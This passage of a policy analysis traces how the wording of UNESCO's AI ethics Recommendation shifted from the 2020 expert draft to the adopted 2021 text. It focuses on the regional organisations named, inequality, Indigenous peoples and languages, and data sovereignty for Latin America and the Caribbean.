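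Two details suggest that someone with local knowledge supplied names. The Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, appears under its Spanish name, "Alianza del Pacífico", in a document originally written in English. The list also includes the Caribbean Telecommunications Union and the Caribbean Public Services Association, which a drafter in Paris would be unlikely to think of first. The joint UN input contains no request to add any of these three organizations.

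The list still fails the test because no regional source is on record asking for these names. Edson Prestes and Constanza Gómez-Mont could have suggested some of them as members of the expert group, and UNESCO's office in Kingston worked with the Caribbean Community regardless of the consultation.

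## What governments changed in 2021 and what the region sought later

In June 2021, government delegates deleted the text's whole list of regional organisations with which UNESCO would collaborate. The list had included the Caribbean Community, MERCOSUR and the region's other organisations for less than ten months. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, the delegates tried to avoid long lists because any list leaves something out and soon becomes dated. They made an exception for three of UNESCO's own ethics bodies.

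Delegates also removed lists of reports and AI frameworks from the preamble, but the rapporteur kept them in an annex to the meeting's final report. The annex mentions work on AI by the European Union, the African Union and the Arab League, but none by a Latin American or Caribbean body. The September addition that seemed most likely to have come from someone in the region is therefore in neither the adopted text nor the annex.

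### How governments negotiated the text

After 48 member states had sent written comments, UNESCO's staff revised the draft and sent it to all member states in March 2021 with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). Without this March draft, comparing the September 2020 and June 2021 texts shows only the combined effect of the written comments and the negotiation, unless the rapporteur mentions the change. For example, the rapporteur describes a draft with eleven policy areas at the start of the negotiation. The September draft had ten, so the extra one, on communication and information, was probably added at the written-comment stage.

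About 300 participants, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, attended the intergovernmental meeting. The first session, from 26 to 30 April, covered only a small part of the text. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had already persuaded delegates to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to their countries. He then arranged informal consultations before the second session in June.

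Most of the detailed bargaining took place in those consultations. Over twelve days, 130 experts from 70 countries spent a little over 40 hours discussing more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, or about eight minutes per amendment. Some paragraphs took hours, so delegates must have dealt with many others very quickly. They often withdrew amendments that attracted no support. The consultations could not make decisions, but the June session approved most paragraphs in the form the consultations had proposed. At least 32 of the 102 states were absent from the consultations, and the rapporteur does not list them.

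There is no known public list of the 48 governments that commented in writing, so it is unclear which Latin American and Caribbean governments were among them. Mexico is the only country in the region that the rapporteur names. José Cruz Pineda Castillo of Mexico was one of four vice-chairs. UNESCO's six regional groups each had one officer, so Mexico held the seat for Latin America and the Caribbean. Mexico therefore helped run the negotiation, but this does not show that it proposed any particular wording.

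The rapporteur attributes positions to seven states: Iran, Japan, Morocco, Poland, Russia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Most are named because they asked to have a concern or reservation recorded. Governments in the region may have had little reason to ask for a mention, either because they were content with the outcome or because they had won amendments that nobody opposed.

The General Conference made no substantive changes in November. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments, but many countries welcomed the text as it stood. Some developing countries, which the briefing doesn't name, said they hoped for future support. The preamble and principles in the June draft and the adopted text differ only in grammar and style. The paragraph numbers also stayed the same, so those given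 below for the 2021 text also apply to the draft.

### Inequality between and within countries

Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNESCO's staff and the delegates softened much of the wording on inequality that the expert group had added after the consultation.

| Subject | September 2020 draft | 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity between countries | "an obligation of solidarity" (28) | "a responsibility of solidarity" (28) |
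| Rural and urban areas | Governments "are obliged to demonstrate equity" (28) | Governments "should promote equity" (28) |
| Wider inequality | "global inequalities" need attention (30) | Digital and knowledge divides "within and between countries" need attention (30) |
| Market power | Poorer countries are exposed to "exploitation by large technology companies" (118) | They are exposed to "abuses of market dominance" (120) |
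| Cooperation between states | Governments should develop "an international legal framework" (85) | No equivalent paragraph |

Paragraph numbers are in brackets.

The first change matters less than it seems because an "obligation" in a non-binding instrument was never enforceable. Under paragraph 28 of the adopted text, which UNESCO (2023) reproduces in English, the most technologically advanced countries should help ensure that the least advanced share in AI's benefits. But the paragraph includes no sum of money, no duty to transfer technology and no definition of "most advanced". Without that definition, Brazil could plausibly be asked to help Haiti while seeking help from the United States.

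The loss of the legal framework was more serious. Under UNESCO's September draft, governments were to develop and implement this framework, with special attention to poorer countries and small island developing states. It might have turned some of the Recommendation's aims into binding commitments. The 2021 text still covers international platforms, research networks and participation in discussions of AI governance. These are useful to small Caribbean states, but they depend on other governments choosing to cooperate.

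Poorer countries also made some gains. The preamble now includes the aim that "no country and no one should be left behind", where the September version referred only to people, and it mentions fair access to AI technologies. The duty to assess how AI affects poverty remained, in paragraph 51. A new sentence in paragraph 120 of UNESCO's June text says that companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that may have none. This is probably the most practical addition for countries that import most of their AI. For example, if a company sold a system for detecting welfare fraud to a Caribbean government with no AI rules, that government could ask the company to meet its home country's standards.

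Delegates argued at length about development. Under the 1986 United Nations Declaration on the Right to Development, development is a human right of every person and all peoples. Iran and other states that the rapporteur does not name wanted the text to mention this right explicitly because of its importance for developing countries. Delegates disagreed about where to put it, and compromised by adding the word "development" to two recitals and citing the Declaration in a third. A government in the region can therefore point to the Declaration when it argues for access to AI, but recitals contain no requests for action, and no policy paragraph includes the right.

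A few states proposed language protecting countries against unilateral coercive measures, which are sanctions that a state or group of states imposes without authority from the UN Security Council. The proposals failed because most delegates considered this a matter of international law and security, outside UNESCO's mandate. Iran reopened the question in June but won only the words "including through multilateralism" in a recital on global cooperation. It asked the rapporteur to record its view that such measures hinder cooperation on AI. The subject mattered to Cuba and Venezuela, which were under United States sanctions at the time. The rapporteur doesn't mention either country, however, and there is no record of how any government in the region argued.

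The problem with the Spanish translation also remained. UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022) still uses the narrower term "países de ingreso mediano bajo", or lower-middle-income countries. The term appears in the preamble, in the aims and in the paragraph on countries that lack infrastructure and skills. It doesn't fit the examples that follow it, which include the least developed countries, many of which are low-income.

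### Indigenous peoples and languages

Delegates removed the three mentions of "indigenous" origin that the experts had added to lists of grounds for non-discrimination. In April, they could not agree on the list and left two of the paragraphs in brackets, which usually mark disputed text. They later returned to a list drawn up by a working group and used it throughout. It includes race, colour, descent, and national, ethnic and social origin, and ends with "any other grounds". The change also removed sexual orientation and gender identity.

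The list still covers Indigenous people who suffer discrimination, most obviously under "ethnic origin" and "descent". The loss is mainly that it no longer names them. The rapporteur does not discuss the word "indigenous" in connection with this list, so the reason for the omission is unclear. Delegates may have objected to the word, or it may have dropped out when they replaced one standard formula with another.

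Under the September draft, governments were to develop online courses and other materials on AI ethics in "local languages". During the consultations, delegates discussed whether to specify local, indigenous or minority languages, and settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages". Most thought that "local" already covered minority languages, but Russia asked the rapporteur to record its concern that not mentioning minority languages could exclude their speakers.

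The resulting text, in paragraph 106, suits much of the region. It names Indigenous languages, which include Quechua and Guaraní. Jamaican Creole is neither an Indigenous language nor, in Jamaica, a minority one, but it is covered as a local language. However, the duty applies only to teaching materials about AI ethics, not to the languages in which AI systems work. On the latter, the final text is weaker than the September draft, which called for communities to have access to AI systems in the languages of their choice. Paragraph 28 refers instead to "locally relevant content and services" and respect for multilingualism.

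Governments kept two of the experts' more substantive additions almost unchanged. Paragraph 85 provides for the involvement of Indigenous communities in environmental AI, and paragraph 94 provides for a participatory approach to using AI for cultural heritage. Governments added "management" of heritage to paragraph 94's aims but did not add a requirement for consent. A museum could therefore consult a community about digitising its ritual objects, digitise them despite its objections, and still claim to have followed the paragraph.

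The final text also gave human rights greater prominence, a less obvious change that Global Partners Digital welcomed in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*. Under paragraph 57, for instance, public authorities should assess whether an AI system would violate the state's human rights obligations and prohibit its use if so. In the September version, they were only to carry out the assessment.

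The new wording gives stronger protection, but its scope may be narrower. The September wording referred to "human rights law, standards and principles", which could easily include the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The new wording refers to states' legal obligations, and the Declaration is not a treaty, so it may not be covered. The difference may matter less in Latin America than elsewhere, because many of its states have ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which requires them to consult Indigenous peoples on measures that affect them directly.

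### Who controls data under the adopted text

The term "data sovereignty", which the experts had introduced in September 2020, does not appear in the corresponding paragraphs of the adopted text, but states kept the power to regulate data that the term described. Paragraph 46 now begins with the rule that "national sovereignty must be respected in the use of data". This opening is firmer than the experts' version, which used "should".

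Paragraph 73 replaced the second September mention, which was in the paragraph on personal data. Oversight of data now "keeps individuals in control of their personal data" and promotes the free flow of information, so the text balances that flow against the control of individuals rather than the state. A government that wanted to keep its citizens' health records on servers in its own country could still rely on paragraph 46, but the policy section would support it less than it would have in September.

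Russia and Iran tried to strengthen national control by asking for a reference to domestic legislation in paragraph 75, which calls on states to promote open data. A large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text already left each country's laws intact and that they had agreed not to weaken the text. The rapporteur doesn't record how any Latin American or Caribbean delegate responded.

Some changes weakened the text's language on individual rights. Some states wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and delegates agreed to stop describing access to information and being told about algorithmic decisions as rights. Privacy remained a right, but accessing and erasing one's personal data, which had been rights in September, became an "ability".

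Paragraph 32 of the adopted text omits the experts' reference to privacy at the "collective level", but paragraph 47 adds respect for Indigenous peoples' "self-governance of their data". The new phrase is in some ways better for Indigenous peoples, because self-governance means that a community makes decisions about its own information, while collective privacy could have meant only that someone else should protect it.

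The phrase was added after the expert group finished its work, and the rapporteur does not mention it. It could have come from any of the 48 governments or two observers that sent written comments, or from an undisputed amendment. Canada, New Zealand and Bolivia are reasonable guesses, but there is no evidence for any of them.

Does the adopted text then recognise Indigenous data sovereignty? It does so only in part. Self-governance is the core of the claim, and a UN standard that mentions it gives Indigenous organisations something to quote to a ministry. But there are large differences between paragraph 47 and the paragraph on states that comes just before it:

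- National sovereignty "must" be respected, whereas measures to respect Indigenous self-governance "should" be adopted, and only "where relevant".
- Paragraph 46 covers all data generated in or passing through a territory. Paragraph 47 has no definition of "their data", so it is unclear whether this includes satellite images of a people's land or recordings that a university made decades ago.
- States have legislatures and regulators through which to use their power. The Recommendation does not assign anyone the task of setting up an equivalent for Indigenous peoples.

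The policy area on data, where governments would look for instructions, does not mention Indigenous peoples. Paragraph 75 on open data still has no exception for restricted material. Under paragraph 77, governments should encourage companies to share the data they collect "with all stakeholders as appropriate", which could easily conflict with a community's own rules about who may see which information. A ministry could follow every paragraph in this policy area and still leave Indigenous communities with no say over data about them.

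### What the region sought later

Unlike the Recommendation, UNESCO's 2023 report on AI and Indigenous peoples in the region includes recommendations addressed directly to technology companies and Indigenous organisations. This difference matters in practice because a company that trains speech-recognition software on an Indigenous language may operate in a country whose government has not acted on paragraph 47, and an Indigenous organisation may want to negotiate with it directly.

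Governments in the region have also discussed AI at a series of summits since 2023. The roadmap and the civil society paper from the June 2026 summit in Santo Domingo are the sources to consult for the region's current priorities. Both are worth reading because a government may ask for more control over data held by foreign companies while a community asks for protection from that same government. A request for Indigenous consent before anyone publishes or trains AI on a community's recordings, or for a fund to pay for computing power in poorer countries, would go beyond the adopted text. Neither request would be evidence of what participants told UNESCO in 2020.
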